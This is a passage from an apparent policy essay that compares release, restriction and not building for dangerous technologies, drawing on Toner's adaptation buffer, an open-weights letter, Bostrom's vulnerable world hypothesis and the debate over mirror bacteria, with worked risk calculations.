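Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published a similar argument. Nuclear controls have required inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even with the advantage of a scarce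 physical material to control.

Toner instead proposes using what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between the first sign that leading models have a dangerous ability and the point when that ability becomes widely available. Governments and companies could use that time to strengthen hospitals' computer security, watch for disease outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to adapt in this way, and presents adaptation as a complement to limits on the AI systems themselves.

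Toner's argument supports temporary restriction. She favours the existing delay before open equivalents of leading closed models appear, and some further targeted delays, because they lengthen the buffer. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities, including trials of how much AI helps people make biological weapons, because earlier warnings would lengthen the buffer.

She admits that the buffer may be too short to prevent a disaster, especially if several threats appear at once. This is a serious problem for her proposal, because open-weight models catch up with the leading ones on cyber tasks within months. A hospital could install many patches in that time, but nobody could develop a universal flu vaccine, another of her examples. Work on the slowest defences has to begin long before a particular model shows they are needed.

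*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated 24 July 2026, makes a broader case for openness. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the group behind it. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI signed after the initial release, and Google was on the August list, but Anthropic was not.

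The letter concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. It also argues that closed models can be breached or misused too, and that relying on a few of them would create "single points of failure". In July, hosted models refused requests from Hugging Face's investigators, which supports the argument about defenders' needs.

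The letter's comparison with open-source software is less convincing. Nobody can find a mistake by reading model weights as a programmer can by reading source code, and a developer cannot issue a correction to every user when some keep copies on their own machines. Kapoor and colleagues agree that access to weights helps outside researchers examine a model, but some of that research also requires the training data. Many signatories also have a commercial interest, because they sell chips, cloud services or products built on open-weight models.

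CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation signed the letter and were also launch partners in Project Glasswing, which restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. These positions are compatible because an organisation can want defenders to get an unusually dangerous model first and still oppose general restrictions on open weights.

### The case for not building

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is an imaginary world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials.

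Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually give civilisation capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely under present conditions. Under these conditions, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing attacks, countries cannot reliably cooperate on global problems, and a few of the world's billions of people want to cause enormous harm. If a million people had a weapon capable of such devastation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one use that year would be 63%.

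One response is to delay or avoid particularly dangerous inventions, though Bostrom doubts that the world could or should halt technological progress in general. He also considers extremely effective preventive policing, including a system in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them, but recognises that this could support tyranny. His vulnerable world hypothesis is hard to test because nobody can inspect inventions that do not exist yet. It is more useful as a reason to examine particular inventions early than as evidence that any one of them would, by default, devastate civilization.

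Mirror bacteria are the clearest current candidate for not building. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but the proteins and DNA of life on Earth almost always take only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm. They wrote that mirror organisms "should not be created", even with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not pose such a danger.

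The main concern is that immune systems and bacteria's natural enemies, which recognise molecules partly by their shape, might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that few existing antibiotics would be likely to work, and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. It also says there are few benefits. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists could probably produce enough of them without a living mirror organism.

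Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, conclude that neither secure laboratories nor medical countermeasures would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A single escape might be impossible to reverse. But their article is not an independent check on the original warning in *Science*. Cooper was one of the 38 people who wrote that warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which the same group established, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*.

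The warning is more persuasive because some of its authors gave up their own work or ideas. Adamala had begun working towards a mirror cell. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that George Church, another author, had once promoted mirror life as a contained system that would not affect other organisms. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, members of the group describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who rarely call for a ban.

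Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* (2025) that limits on basic research would be premature. Researchers cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, and a mirror cell would be much harder to make. Dozens of mirror molecules are already in development as drugs for cancer and other diseases. Zhu also questioned how well mirror bacteria would evade immune systems, since some of their molecules might provoke a stronger response than mirror proteins or DNA do alone.

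Zhu agrees that nobody should create organisms, mirror or ordinary, that endanger people or the environment, so the dispute is mainly about how early to stop. WHO says some scientists want to rule out mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins. Zhu's laboratory has been working on a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and expects it to speed up drug discovery. Zhu would wait until someone assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell, then use the remaining time to introduce rules against dangerous mirror organisms.

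This checkpoint would protect useful research, but it depends on governments acting quickly once researchers reach it. By then, more laboratories might have the necessary skills and a financial interest in continuing. The time available is also uncertain. WHO puts mirror life at least a decade away, while a speaker at the Japanese symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads* gave a range of 10 to 30 years.

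Official responses have been cautious but mostly voluntary. In 2025, participants at a biotechnology conference signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's research funding agency only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders before stronger government action. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief published by the United Nations University, calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high.

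Not building is unusually practical for mirror bacteria because nobody has made one, doing so would require a large investment, and other methods could provide most of the benefits. There is also nothing to steal until someone makes one. A state could still pursue the work in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty. Not building is much less practical for AI models that find software flaws, because several companies already have them and many customers want them.

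### A flaw and a pathogen

Suppose an AI model finds a serious flaw in a popular program, and the maker can patch it in three weeks. Never building such models would leave the flaw in place for someone else to find. Keeping the flaw secret forever would be little better, because at a rediscovery rate of 15% a year, the chance that someone else finds it is about 1% in three weeks but 80% in ten years. The best policy is therefore to keep the flaw secret until the patch is released, and then publish the details.

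This is harder when a model finds flaws far faster than maintainers can patch them, as Claude Mythos Preview did. The case for wider access is strongest when more people can use the model to write and install patches, and weaker when they would mainly find more flaws for the same few volunteers to fix.

Suppose a laboratory could create a contagious pathogen for which no vaccine or treatment exists. Publishing the method would help attackers without giving defenders a specific countermeasure. Masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection might limit an outbreak, but they would not make publication safe. If attackers had no other way to obtain the pathogen, nearly all the harm they caused with it would result from publication.

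Restriction is safer than publication, but every laboratory that keeps the pathogen may lose control of it. If five laboratories each had a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in ten years would be 39%. If nobody creates the pathogen, it cannot leak, so not building it is the best policy unless the research offers a very large benefit that safer work cannot provide. For a pathogen that already exists, such as smallpox, governments need both tight restriction and general preparation for outbreaks.

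A general AI model may help with both computer security and biology. A developer that releases the weights to help people patch software also releases the biological knowledge they contain, unless it can reliably remove that knowledge first. Experience with the genome model Evo 2 suggests that removal is difficult. A strong case for open release in cybersecurity may therefore fail for a model that would also help someone make a pathogen.

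### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement is factual, and better evidence could reduce it. Commey lists several quantities that nobody has measured, including how long states need to find substitutes, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from people who can act only after a public release. For mirror bacteria, researchers can test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without making a living organism.

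Some arguments for restriction also mix different threats. Toner finds that many people who publicly argue for keeping AI from terrorists are at least as worried that AI will escape human control, and expect to need restrictions only for a short time. Their practical proposals may be close to hers. Her argument for adaptation does not cover loss of control, because society has little experience adapting to machines more capable than people.

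Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose that restricting a model would lead to 100 deaths a year because doctors and defenders lacked a useful tool, while releasing it would create a one-in-ten-million chance each year of killing a billion people. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year either way. Someone who counts only expected deaths would be indifferent, but someone who thinks humanity should take special care to avoid irreversible catastrophes would choose restriction. In practice, nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably. If it were one in a million, release would cause ten times as many expected deaths as restriction.

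People also disagree about how much weight to give the future. Commey discounts future costs and benefits at 35% a year, so harm ten years away counts for about 3% of the same harm today. At 3% a year, it would count for 74%. Commey includes the permanent cost of releasing weights separately. Someone more concerned about later generations could increase that cost, but the model includes no method for deciding by how much.

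Surveillance can harm people by limiting their liberty, even if it saves lives. Two people might agree that monitoring every powerful computer would prevent one major attack in a century, and still disagree about whether governments should have that power. Some of that disagreement may be about facts, since a person who distrusts their government may expect it to use the monitoring against critics.

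Release and restriction also distribute benefits and harms differently. Restriction can leave small hospitals and poorer countries without tools that large companies have. Release can narrow that gap but increase the total capacity for harm, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. For example, a company may benefit from a free image model while someone who never used it becomes the subject of fake sexual images.
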